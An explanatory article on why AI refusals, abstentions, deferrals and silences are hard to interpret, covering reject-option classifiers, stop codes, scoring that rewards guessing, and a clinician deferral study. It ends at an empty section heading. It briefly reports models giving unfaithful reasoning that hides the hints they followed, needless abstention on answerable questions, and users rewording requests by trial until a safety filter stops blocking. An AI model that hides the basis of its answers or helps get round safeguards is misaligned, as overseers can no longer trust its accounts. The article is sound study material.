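# Why an AI System's Deliberate Non-Response Is Hard to Interpret from Outside

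## What counts as a deliberate non-response

A *non-response* is any case in which an artificial intelligence system does not deliver the answer or action that someone requested or expected. The cause may be a fault, such as a server outage. But the system may also be working as its developers built it, as when a chatbot declines to explain how to make a weapon, or a medical classifier returns "no decision" on a blurred scan and leaves the case to a doctor. People outside the system often cannot tell a fault from a decision, and even when they can, they may not learn the reason for the decision.

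El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, describes a small case of this kind. El Touny asked Microsoft's assistant Copilot to summarise two public documents, a magazine article and a think-tank report, on the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot gave no summary and cited "blocked content". A later attempt ended the same way, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all summarised the material. El Touny attributed the refusal to a mixture of developer policy, caution about hazardous information and a filter for graphic content. This explanation may be right, but it is a guess. A temporary fault is unlikely because Copilot refused twice, and the other assistants' summaries show that the task was feasible. The refusal could still have come from the model's training or from a filter in front of the model.

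Without the words "blocked content", there are more possible explanations for why a user got no usable response. The system may be down. The model may have declined on safety grounds, or lacked the knowledge to answer reliably. A filter may have stopped the request before the model processed it. A long task may have paused to wait for someone's approval. If the system is an agent, meaning software that selects its own actions over many steps, its selection rule may have ranked staying silent above every other option.

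### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A non-response to a request that the system treats as one not to fulfil, usually on grounds of safety or policy | A chatbot declines to write malware |
| Abstention | A non-response for want of a sufficient basis for a reliable answer | A model replies "I don't know" when asked the population of an obscure village |
| Deferral | An abstention that hands the decision to a person or another system | A mail filter passes a doubtful message to the security team |
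| Suspension | A halt to a task already under way, for good or until some condition holds | A coding agent stops before deleting files and waits for approval |
| Silence | A non-response with no message, so that nothing marks that a decision took place | A meeting assistant has the missing figure and does not speak |
| Safeguard block | A non-response that a filter outside the model imposes | A filter cuts off a reply halfway through |

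These terms overlap because they classify non-responses by different features. Refusal and abstention differ in the reason for not answering, while silence is defined by what the observer sees and a safeguard block by which component acted. A filter that leaves the user with a blank screen produces both a safeguard block and a silence.

Researchers use "refusal" and "abstention" differently. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, separate safety refusal, where a model declines a harmful request even though it could comply, from epistemic abstention, where it lacks evidence or the question rests on a false premise. The two can look alike. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, call both abstention. They say a system should abstain if nobody could answer the query as posed, if the model has too little confidence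 in its response, or if the query or response conflicts with human values. von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, call both refusal, then divide refusals into "cannot" and "should not". Lim and colleagues' narrower usage is more useful for interpretation because an observer wants to know why the model did not answer, and using one word for both cases hides the reason.

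Researchers disagree more sharply about silence. Wen and colleagues class ignoring a question as a failure to follow instructions rather than as abstention. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, study assistants that must keep choosing whether to join a conversation, and they treat doing nothing as "a meaningful outcome rather than missing output". Each position makes sense in its setting, because people expect a reply to a direct question but mostly don't expect an assistant to join a conversation between other people.

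A non-response can be identified by how the reply reads or by whether it delivers what the user requested. Von Recum and colleagues count a response as a refusal if a large enough share of human annotators reads it as one. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) check whether the response contains the requested content, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or do the reverse. This second test applies to more cases. It also covers a filter that returns only an error code, which Li and colleagues describe as "in some ways a maximally bare refusal", whereas annotators can do little with an empty reply.

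A non-response is deliberate when the system's decision rule, training or safeguards selected it. The word implies no wish, awareness or intention in the system. By this definition, a vending machine's failure to dispense is deliberate if the machine rejected a bent coin, but not if it jammed.

Some cases are borderline. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes empty messages marked as a normal end of turn. A common cause is developer code that places text directly after a tool's results, a pattern the model follows by ending its turn. This silence counts as deliberate because the model's learned behaviour selected it, even though nobody wanted it. A reply cut off by a length limit does not count, because the cutoff involved no weighing of whether to answer.

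### Four mechanisms

A certainty threshold is the simplest way to build a system that can decline. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea to 1970. The starting point is a classifier *h*, a program that assigns every input *x* to some class, however strange the input. A designer adds a function *r*(*x*) that measures how certain the classification is, a threshold θ, and a reject symbol ∅ that means "no decision". Apart from the choice of symbol, this is the formulation of Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*:

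$$h'(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } r(x) \ge \theta \\ \varnothing & \text{if } r(x) < \theta \end{cases}$$

The new classifier *h*′ has a *reject option*. Artelt and colleagues illustrate this with a case of deferral, a mail filter that removes messages it classifies as malicious with high certainty, delivers those it classifies as benign with high certainty, and sends the rest to a person.

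*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) sets *r*(*x*) to the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any class. If the mail filter gives a message a 0.7 probability of being malicious and 0.3 of being benign, *r*(*x*) is 0.7. The filter then returns ∅ if θ is 0.9 and "malicious" if θ is 0.6. The message and the classifier are the same in both cases, and only θ, which somebody chose, is different. Raising θ makes the classifier reject more inputs. With two classes, a classifier with a θ of 0.5 or less never rejects anything, because the two probabilities sum to 1 and the higher one is therefore at least 0.5.

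Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to reject an input. In *ambiguity rejection*, the classifier cannot recover the right answer for the input, for example because the classes overlap there. In *novelty rejection*, the input is too unlike the training data. The output is the same symbol, ∅, in both cases. How much an observer can learn about the reason depends partly on how the system is built. If the rejector is a separate filter applied before the classifier, it is fairly clear why a prediction did or did not appear. If one model learns both to predict and to reject, the two effects cannot be distinguished inside it.

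Chatbots run on language models, which generate text piece by piece, and their refusals usually come from training, with no explicit θ. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, some of which are refusals. They adjust the model's parameters to make the example responses more probable, or they collect rankings of alternative responses and shift the model towards the preferred ones. Von Recum and colleagues point out that in this phase the model implicitly learns to predict from the instructions and the input whether a refusal should follow. The model generates "I can't help with that" by the same process as a recipe. Developers can train abstention in the same way. Wen and colleagues describe a dataset whose makers replaced a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and then trained on the result.

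An external filter runs outside the model, typically as a second classifier that checks the request, the emerging reply or both. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when such a filter stops a request to one of the newer Claude models, the developer's program receives a technically successful response with empty content, the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber". The category can also be permanently null. Legitimate security work can trigger the cyber filter too, so a category shows what the filter reacted to, but not whether the request was harmful. The filter may also stop a reply after part of it has been sent. Server errors and rate limits are returned as errors, not as successful responses.

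Anthropic and OpenAI use the label "refusal" for different things. Anthropic's "refusal" code marks a safeguard block, as defined above. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. In OpenAI's *Chat* reference for developers, the code "content_filter" marks a filter's intervention, and a field named "refusal" holds the message in which the model declines. A developer who moves from one company to the other and assumes "refusal" means the same thing will misidentify which component acted.

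The remaining mechanism is an action policy, meaning a rule that maps each situation to one of the available actions, where doing nothing is one of those actions. *Speak for Me* (2026) describes an agent that attends meetings on a person's behalf. Its options include answering a direct question, chiming in unprompted and "Remain_Silent", which is the default when speaking would be socially inappropriate or strategically weak. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, built an assistant that watches a user's screen and chooses among staying silent, asking whether help is welcome and helping directly. Mendi and Bent give the example of a tutoring system that lets a student struggle productively. In such systems inaction may well be the most common choice, and the policy produces each instance of it just as it produces speech.

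One product can contain all four mechanisms. A request may pass a filter, reach a model with trained refusals, trigger a search tool with its own confidence threshold, and end in an agent loop that can choose to wait.

### Explaining an output

Most techniques for explaining AI systems give an *output-based explanation*, an account of why the system produced a particular output. If the mail filter labels a message malicious, for example, a *feature attribution* scores how much each part of the input counted for or against that label. It might show that the link to an unknown domain counted most towards the label, the word "urgent" counted a little, and the familiar sender counted against it. LIME, a popular method of this type, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on each and fits a simple model to the results. The features that matter most in the simple model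 serve as the explanation.

A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the result. For the same message, it might be that the filter would have labelled it benign if the link had led to the bank's own site. To compute one, a program searches for an input that receives the other label and is as close as possible to the original. Often several alterations qualify, and someone has to choose which to show.

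Both methods require an output to analyze. A reject symbol formally counts as one, so researchers have been able to adapt these methods to classifiers that decline. A written refusal also provides text to analyze, but that text is about declining and doesn't contain the missing answer. Silence, as Khan and colleagues note, produces no visible interaction to explain. The person left waiting usually wants a *why-not explanation*, an account of why the system did not produce an expected output, which would require working back from the absence of an output to its cause.

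### Who is observing

An outside observer's ability to interpret a non-response depends heavily on what they can see. A user sees only the screen, which may show a sentence of refusal, a notice or nothing. Anthropic tells users of its Fable models that after a block they can edit the message and try again, or send it to a less capable model. Some people get their answer this way, and others learn by trial and error which wording caused the block. Users may also never notice a block, because developers can have the service automatically pass a declined request to another model. The response then names the model that answered, but users see that name only if the application displays it.

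A supervisor, the person who runs the system day to day and is responsible for it, can read codes that the screen doesn't show. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, has separate codes for filtered content, a guardrail's intervention, a paused turn, a cancellation and an interruption for human input. These codes identify which component stopped the work, but they help only if someone checks them. Anthropic warns that monitoring error rates alone will miss its models' refusals, because they arrive as successful responses.

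Evaluators, who test systems before or after release, can methodically repeat a request and compare models, as El Touny did by hand, and can also change one word of the request at a time. Their tools also keep some of the technical detail. Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports a block by Anthropic's filter under the stop reason "content_filter", together with the structured details. If the developer has released the model's parameters, evaluators can also measure the model's internal states.

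An auditor working after the event depends on whatever records exist. If the system logged a response with a stop code, the auditor can start there. But a meeting assistant that stayed quiet leaves no record unless its developers made it log its decisions not to speak.

Even someone with access to the settings cannot always tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. In 2025 a developer on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, switched off the content filters and still received the reply "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." Jha (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, answered that the cause was "likely" the model's own refusal behaviour and not Azure's filtering.

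## Why a missing answer is harder to explain than an answer

A missing answer seems harder to explain than an answer for four reasons. First, different causes can produce the same non-response. Second, an observer can check an answer against the facts, but can check an abstention only against the answer that the system withheld. Third, "Why not?" is an incomplete question until someone states what they expected instead. Fourth, a system with a certainty threshold may answer one request and decline a nearly identical one, which makes it look erratic. The opposing view is that a refusal is just another output and that explaining any output raises the same problems, which defeats part of this argument but not all of it.

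### Many causes, one appearance

Imagine an assistant that returns a blank screen for 10% of requests. Suppose that an outage causes the blank in 4% of all requests, a safety refusal in 3%, missing knowledge in 2% and an external filter in 1%. (The numbers are only illustrative.) A user who sees a blank should then give an outage a probability of 4/10, or 40%, a safety refusal 30%, missing knowledge 20% and a filter 10%. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

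$$P(\text{cause}\mid\text{silence}) = \frac{P(\text{cause}) \times P(\text{silence}\mid\text{cause})}{P(\text{silence})}$$

In this example each cause always produces silence, so *P*(silence | cause) is 1 for all four. Silence rules out the 90% of requests that went well, but it leaves the relative probabilities of the four causes unchanged.

Most people would now try again. Suppose an outage has a 0.1 probability of lasting until the second attempt, while each of the other causes has a 0.95 probability of blocking the request again. To update the shares, the user multiplies each one by the probability of a second blank, which gives 0.04 for the outage, 0.285 for the refusal, 0.19 for missing knowledge and 0.095 for the filter. These products sum to 0.61, and dividing each by 0.61 gives the new shares.

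| Cause | Share after one blank | Probability that the blank recurs | Share after two blanks | Share after three blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 40% | 0.10 | 7% | 1% |
| Safety refusal | 30% | 0.95 | 47% | 50% |
| Missing knowledge | 20% | 0.95 | 31% | 33% |
| Filter | 10% | 0.95 | 16% | 17% |

(Rounding makes the last two columns sum to 101%.) Two blanks nearly rule out a fault. But the three deliberate causes would keep their ratio of 3:2:1 even after a hundred blanks, because a test can separate two causes only if they make different results likely. The user's ranking of these causes therefore depends entirely on the starting shares, which users rarely know. If filters were three times as common as safety refusals, instead of the reverse, the user would see the same blanks.

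A better test is to change the request. The user might ask an easier question on the same subject. Suppose the chance of a blank is now 0.2 if the system lacks the knowledge, 0.9 if the cause is either the refusal or the filter, and 0.1, as before, if there is an outage. After a third blank, the shares become 67% for the refusal, 22% for the filter, 10% for missing knowledge and 1% for the outage. Missing knowledge is now unlikely, but the ratio of refusal to filter is still 3:1, since both react to the subject. To tell those two apart, the user needs a test that would give different results for each, or access to a stop code.

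A wrong answer can also have several causes, but its content usually favours some of them. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the reply gives the year in which a different bridge of the same name opened. The model has probably confused the two bridges, because few other errors would produce exactly that year. In terms of Bayes' rule, *P*(answer | cause) differs from cause to cause. A blank screen has no content to provide this kind of evidence. A written message provides some, because "I don't know" and "I can't help with that" point to different causes if the system uses them consistently. The cause is therefore hardest to infer from silence, easier from a written refusal, and easier still from an accurate stop code.

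### Checking an answer that never came

If an AI system gives someone a date of birth, they can check it in a reference book. "I don't know" contains no date to check. Whether the system was right to abstain depends on what it would otherwise have answered. If that answer would have been correct, the system was too cautious.

Most tests of language models count an abstention as a failure, which avoids the question of why the model abstained. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse tests that award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If *p* is the probability that a model's best guess is right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores higher even at *p* = 1/365, the chance of guessing a random birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such scoring abstention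 is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the right answer. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they checked, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking scheme may still rank an abstention below a passable reply that contains fabrications.

The effect is easy to see in figures from a blog post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). They come from SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions:

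| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, 24% to gpt-5-thinking-mini's 22%. But if one point were subtracted for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Of the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right and o4-mini got 24%. An outsider who sees only gpt-5-thinking-mini's 22% accuracy cannot know that the model declined to answer two thirds of the questions it didn't get right.

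Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target *t* in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when *p* > *t*. At *t* = 0.5 a mistake costs one point, and at *t* = 0.9 it costs nine.

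Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a version of this rule on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four models had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering. A stated threshold therefore lets an evaluator judge a model's abstentions in bulk, but it doesn't make a single "I don't know" any easier to check.

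The same problem can be analyzed precisely for classifiers. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats every abstention as a missing data point, a prediction that the classifier formed but did not reveal. The paper defines the *counterfactual score* as the average score the classifier would get if it could not abstain, and examines when an outsider can estimate it.

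If the classifier always abstains on certain inputs, an outsider cannot determine how accurate it would be without the reject option. Suppose it labels 900 of 1,000 images, gets 810 of those right and abstains on the other 100. Its accuracy on all 1,000 could be anything from 81%, if every withheld prediction was wrong, to 91%, if every one was right. Testing a million images would leave the same ten-point gap, because the classifier would still abstain on the same kind of image.

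An evaluator can estimate the accuracy of withheld predictions if the classifier reveals some of them at random. For example, if it reveals its prediction for a random one in ten of 1,000 difficult images, the evaluator sees about 100 predictions. If 60 of them are right, 60% is a fair estimate for all 1,000. Choe and colleagues set two conditions for this. The decision to abstain must be unrelated to the score once the input is known, which holds if the test data are independent of the training data. Every input must also have some chance of getting a prediction. They suggest that in safety-critical uses someone may have to impose this second condition by policy. That seems feasible for a medical classifier under test, but it is hard to imagine a developer agreeing to it for requests about weapons, where a randomly revealed answer could do the harm the refusal was meant to prevent.

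Even an evaluator who has the hidden predictions must decide whether their accuracy should count for or against a classifier that abstains. Choe and colleagues give a higher score when the hidden predictions are accurate, because someone may need them later, for instance as a backup when another system fails. They contrast this with a measure from Condessa and colleagues (2017), which gives a higher score when the hidden predictions are inaccurate, on the reasoning that a classifier should abstain only where it would have done badly.

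One important exception is a question that has no answer, because an evaluator can then mark an abstention as correct. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models classified 200 made-up names of microbe species, with a prompt that allowed "NA" for unknown species. Of 11,399 replies, 66% were a correct "NA", 33.6% assigned a category to a nonexistent species, and 0.3% were technical failures with no result. The researchers could count the failures separately because deliberate abstentions had their own label.

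A good score on such a test doesn't show why the system abstained, since a program that printed "NA" every time would get full marks. Evaluators also need to include answerable questions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses both kinds. In one part, 100 questions come without supporting evidence, and only a reply that begins with "ABSTAIN" counts as correct. In another part, which included some answerable questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained needlessly on 10% of the answerable ones.

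Safety refusals need a different standard because people usually dispute whether the system should have answered. An observer can check whether the developer's published policy permits the refusal. Even if it does, the policy may not have caused the refusal, because the model might have lacked the knowledge to comply anyway.

### What the observer expected instead

When people ask why something happened, they usually have an alternative in mind. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed over 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concluded that a why-question compares what happened with something that did not happen, which the philosopher Peter Lipton called the *fact* and the *foil*. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it shut, but not why she didn't turn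 on the air conditioning instead, because the heat was a reason to do either. The person asking usually doesn't state the foil, so the listener has to guess it.

Lipton also gave a rule for answering, quoted in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018): to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. This makes explaining easier. In Miller's example of a program that classifies pictures of insects and spiders, the reason for "beetle" rather than "spider" is that the animal has six legs, and nobody needs to mention its eyes or wings. The rule stops helping when the foil is just "not P", because Lipton showed that the explanation then requires all the causes of P. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that such a complete explanation would be too demanding for the listener, so people narrow the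 foil down, often from context.

An ordinary output suggests a foil, the alternative to compare it with. As *Contrastive Explanation* points out, people are more likely to ask "why crow rather than magpie?" than "why crow rather than emu?" A blank screen suggests no particular alternative, so someone looking at one tends to ask, "Why didn't it answer?" That question is difficult because the silence has to be compared with every reply the system could have given.

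El Touny's failed request to Copilot shows that the explanation for a refusal depends on the foil. If the question is why Copilot refused when ChatGPT produced a summary, the answer would have to cite a difference between two companies' policies or filters. If the question is why Copilot refused this article when it summarises others, the subject or the graphic content matters. If the question is why Copilot refused outright when it could have left out the disturbing parts, the answer might depend on whether a filter acted before the model wrote anything. A correct answer to one question may be useless for the others, even though all three concern the same refusal.

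Software can compute contrastive explanations, but someone has to supply the foil. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines a family of problems of the form "Why P but not Q?" in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Its method finds causes for both P and Q and compares them explicitly. For a non-response, the foil Q would have to be a particular answer or type of answer.

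Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil, an implied alternative to what happened. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that questions asked out of curiosity often have none. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) summarises Ruben's view that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts without a special theory. Even if both objections are right, non-responses are still hard to explain. A person who asks why a system stayed silent usually asks because they expected something else, and a reply that doesn't address that expectation won't help them.

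The philosophy of omissions has a related problem. Bernstein, in *The Metaphysics of Omissions*, gives the standard example of a gardener who fails to water a plant, which then dies. The gardener's failure clearly seems to have caused the death. But the neighbours also failed to water the plant, as did everyone else, and few people would call all of them causes. Philosophers who accept absences as causes must explain why only the gardener counts, while those who reject absences as causes must deny that the gardener caused the death.

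Abstentions for lack of knowledge raise the same puzzle. Suppose a model says it does not know the population of a village. The training data did not contain the figure, but it is also true that no search tool ran, the user attached no document, and the developer did not set a lower threshold for answering. If any of these had been different, the model might have given a number. Which absence people call "the reason" depends partly on who they think should have acted. In *The Absent Relata Problem*, Botterill and Lavelle recommend that an account of causation by absence start from contrastive explanation and also investigate the processes that actually took place. For the village, that would mean stating the expected answer and then tracing what the system did, such as whether it searched.

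A missing answer also has more possible explanations than an answer. Suppose a system answers only if its server is running, its filter passes the request, the model does not decline, and the model's certainty clears a threshold. Each condition either holds or fails, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The system answers only when all four conditions hold, so any of the other 15 combinations could explain a missing answer.

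In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Lim, Dey and Avrahami tested whether a similar imbalance affects understanding. More than 200 participants saw examples of decisions, some with explanations, from a decision tree, a system that runs a series of checks on an input and ends in one of two outputs. They were then tested on how well they understood the system. A "why" explanation described the one path the input had taken through the tree, while a "why not" explanation had to deal with several paths that would have led to the other output. Participants given "why" explanations understood the system better than those given "why not" explanations.

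The "why not" explanations did worse even though the setting favoured them. The system always produced one of two outputs, so participants knew exactly what the alternative was and never had to interpret a missing output.

Later work has only begun to fill this gap. Khan and colleagues write that little is known about how users make sense of a proactive assistant's decisions not to act. Their study let 16 people inspect such decisions and asked how they judged them, rather than testing how accurately they understood the system. The 2009 result is therefore only indirect evidence about silence.

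### Similar requests, different endings

With a certainty threshold of 0.9, the mail filter labels a message malicious if it estimates the probability of malice at 0.91, but returns no decision if it estimates 0.89. The two messages might differ by a single word. The filter's certainty differs only slightly between them, but the user sees one message removed and the other passed to a person. The reject option also gives the filter two points where its result changes, at probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, instead of one at 0.5.

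The user usually cannot see the threshold for answering, and it may change. In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, the same questions came with four different thresholds. Someone who saw the replies but not the instructions could see a model answer a question and later decline it, and conclude that the model was unreliable. Someone who also saw the instructions could attribute the change to the different threshold.

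Language models normally select each piece of text partly by chance. If a model declines a borderline request with probability 0.5, two identical attempts will end differently half the time. If the probability is 0.95, they will end differently about one time in ten.

This randomness also makes a refusal look like a fault. Suppose the second attempt in the blank-screen example succeeds. With the original numbers, the probability that the first blank was an outage rises to 92%, so the user can reasonably dismiss it. But if safety refusals recur with a probability of only 0.5, the probability of an outage is 69%. Many users would still assume the blank was a glitch, even though there is a 29% chance that the model first refused the request and then fulfilled it.

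Choe and colleagues show that random abstention lets an evaluator estimate how good the withheld predictions are. But it also makes each abstention look more arbitrary to the person who receives it.

### The case for treating a refusal as one more output

Formally, a refusal is an output. A classifier with a reject option can return ∅ instead of a label such as "malicious", and researchers have computed explanations for ∅ by treating it as an extra class. A language model generates refusals as it generates any other text, and researchers can measure internal signals that different refusals partly share. On this view, the methods that explain other outputs will also explain refusals, and the four difficulties come either from the general problems of explaining AI systems or from poor labelling.

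The view is strongest for erratic behaviour, because answers can be as unstable as refusals. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it replied "2" or "3" in ten trials, though there is only one. Ordinary classifiers also switch abruptly from one label to another at a boundary, so abrupt changes are not specific to non-response. At most, a switch between two labels is easier to accept than a switch from a label to no answer, because a person can see that a bird looks like something between a crow and a magpie but usually cannot see how certain a classifier is.

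A proof about classifiers also counts against the claim that "why not?" is inherently harder to answer than "why?". *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) compares two types of explanation for a classifier's result. An *abductive explanation* answers "why?" with a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the result, whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive explanation* answers "why not something else?" with a minimal set of features that, if changed, could change the result. The paper proves that the explanations of each type are the *minimal hitting sets* of the other. A minimal hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection and no member that could be dropped. Anyone with the complete list of one type can therefore derive the complete list of the other.

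In the system with four conditions, each condition can be treated as a feature. When all four hold and the system answers, there is one "why" explanation, the four conditions together, and there are four "why not" explanations, since the failure of any one condition would have prevented the answer. If the filter blocks the request and the model's certainty is also too low, the missing answer has two "why" explanations, because either failure guarantees it, but only one "why not" explanation, that both would have to change. The number of explanations depends on how the system combines its conditions and on what happened in the particular case, and a missing answer can have a very short explanation.

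But the proof assumes a complete logical description of the system. An engineer who has that description can find both failures and tell the user that removing the filter will not be enough. A user with a blank screen cannot list the conditions, let alone find out which ones failed. So "why not?" remains hard to answer when the user lacks access to the system and has not stated the foil, meaning what they expected instead. It would be easier to answer if the user said what they expected and the system disclosed which conditions failed.

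Answers can also look the same despite having different causes. A correct answer may come from stored knowledge, a search result or a lucky guess, and right-or-wrong scoring does not distinguish between them. A refusal with an accurate stop code may well be easier to diagnose than a wrong answer. Silence, and stock phrases that a system uses whatever the cause, remain hard to interpret because they give the observer no content to reason from. Developers could remove much of this difficulty by accurately labelling the cause of each non-response.

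Explanations of ordinary answers are also often unfaithful, so refusals are not unusual in lacking good ones. Mendi and Bent summarise research on language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Models have followed misleading hints in a question without mentioning them, and have reached the same answer after researchers cut short or corrupted the reasoning. In some cases, their internal state already encoded the answer before the reasoning began.

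This objection is right about explanations, but a user can check an answer, such as a date, even when the model's account of how it found the answer is wrong. When a model declines and gives a wrong account of why, the user has no answer to check. Calling ∅ an output does not reveal the prediction behind it, and Choe and colleagues show that outside testing cannot reveal it either if a classifier always abstains on the same inputs. The advantage of answers is smaller where they are hard to check, as with legal advice or a forecast for the next decade. For factual questions the advantage is large, and better labels would not remove it, because a label can give the reason the system withheld an answer without showing whether that answer would have been right.

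## How people interpret a system that declines to answer

Researchers who evaluate AI systems that defer to people often assume that a person who receives no prediction decides as if there were no AI system. This simplifies testing, because they can collect people's decisions and the system's predictions separately, then calculate their combined performance by using the person's decision wherever the system abstained. But the calculation is wrong if the abstention changes what the person decides. Two experiments have found that it does, with clinicians missing more treatments that patients needed in one and people becoming more accurate in the other.

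### Clinicians and a tool that defers

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients in nine American states. About three quarters were physicians, and most of the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. The researchers wrote 45 case descriptions based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, or severe shortness of breath. It has three common causes, each with its own standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient may have any combination of the three or none, so each case requires three separate decisions.

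Each clinician worked through nine cases online, the first three without AI. In the other six, an AI model scored the likelihood of each disease from 0 to 100. The researchers had picked out 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and about nine in ten of those 28 were wrong. One group of 125 clinicians saw all the predictions. The other 134 clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those 28, and still saw the rest. A clinician in this second group might see a high score for heart failure, a low one for COPD and the deferral message for pneumonia.

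The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to estimate its own certainty, and that estimate might miss many errors. The researchers avoided this problem so they could measure how people respond to the message.

The results below cover only the decisions where the model's prediction was one of those 28. "Missed treatments" is the share of needed treatments that clinicians did not give. Of the decisions about a disease the patient did not have, "unneeded treatments" is the share in which the clinician treated it anyway.

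| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Missed treatments | Unneeded treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The inaccurate predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Inaccurate predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them recovered 5. The remaining gap, between 55% with predictions withheld and 62% without AI, could be due to chance. Withholding the predictions prevented nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the extra missed ones. Clinicians who saw the message instead of a prediction missed 42% of needed treatments, about as many as those who saw the wrong predictions. That was a statistically significant increase from the 31% missed without AI, which is about what they would have missed if they had ignored the message.

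This matters because the two errors are not equally harmful. Jabbour and colleagues argue that in acute respiratory failure, failing to treat may do more harm than treating unnecessarily, and they cite a review of delayed antibiotics in severe bacterial infections. A hospital that compared only accuracy would correctly conclude that deferral is better than showing bad predictions, but it would overlook the patients who went without treatment.

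The clinicians had also been told what the message meant. Before going on, everyone in the deferral group had to answer a question about it. The right answer was that the tool might believe the patient had the condition or might believe the patient did not, but was not giving its input, so the clinician should judge alone. The two wrong answers were that the tool believed the patient had the condition and that it believed the patient did not. A guess would be right one time in three, and Jabbour and colleagues accept that some participants may not have fully understood. Still, the check makes ignorance of the message's meaning a less likely explanation.

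Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that clinicians took the deferral to mean that the disease was absent, which would be a natural mistake for anyone used to alarms. Suppose that 40% of similar patients have pneumonia. If the tool defers equally often for patients with and without pneumonia, a deferral is no evidence either way, and the probability stays at 40%. But if a clinician treats the tool as an alarm that goes off for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, the absence of an alarm lowers the clinician's estimate to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.54), or 13%, and the clinician may reasonably decide against antibiotics. The arithmetic is correct, but the clinician has misunderstood when the tool gives a prediction.

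The second explanation is *availability bias*, the tendency to judge something as more likely if it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a score for heart failure and none for pneumonia may think more about heart failure. The two explanations make different predictions. If clinicians read a deferral as "no", they should miss treatments even when the tool defers on all three diseases. If the visible scores distract them, the effect should disappear in that case, because there are no scores to see. The experiment did not compare these situations.

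Another possible cause is that clinicians became tired or hurried. The cases without AI always came first, and missed treatments rose by almost the same amount in both groups afterwards. A third group that worked through all nine cases without AI would have tested this directly.

The results for clinicians with experience of AI count against tiredness as an explanation. Under deferral, missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points (from 35% to 37%) among the 78 who had used a clinical decision support tool before, but by 13 points (from 30% to 43%) among the 181 who had not, although both groups saw their cases in the same order. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that experienced users may better understand the weaknesses of AI, but warn that this group contained more men, older people and physicians. Job role alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because missed treatments rose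 by 11 points among physicians and by 10 among the other clinicians. The researchers did not test these subgroup differences for statistical significance, and the experiment was too small to do so reliably, so it is still unclear whether people learn to interpret deferrals correctly with practice.

### Wildlife photographs

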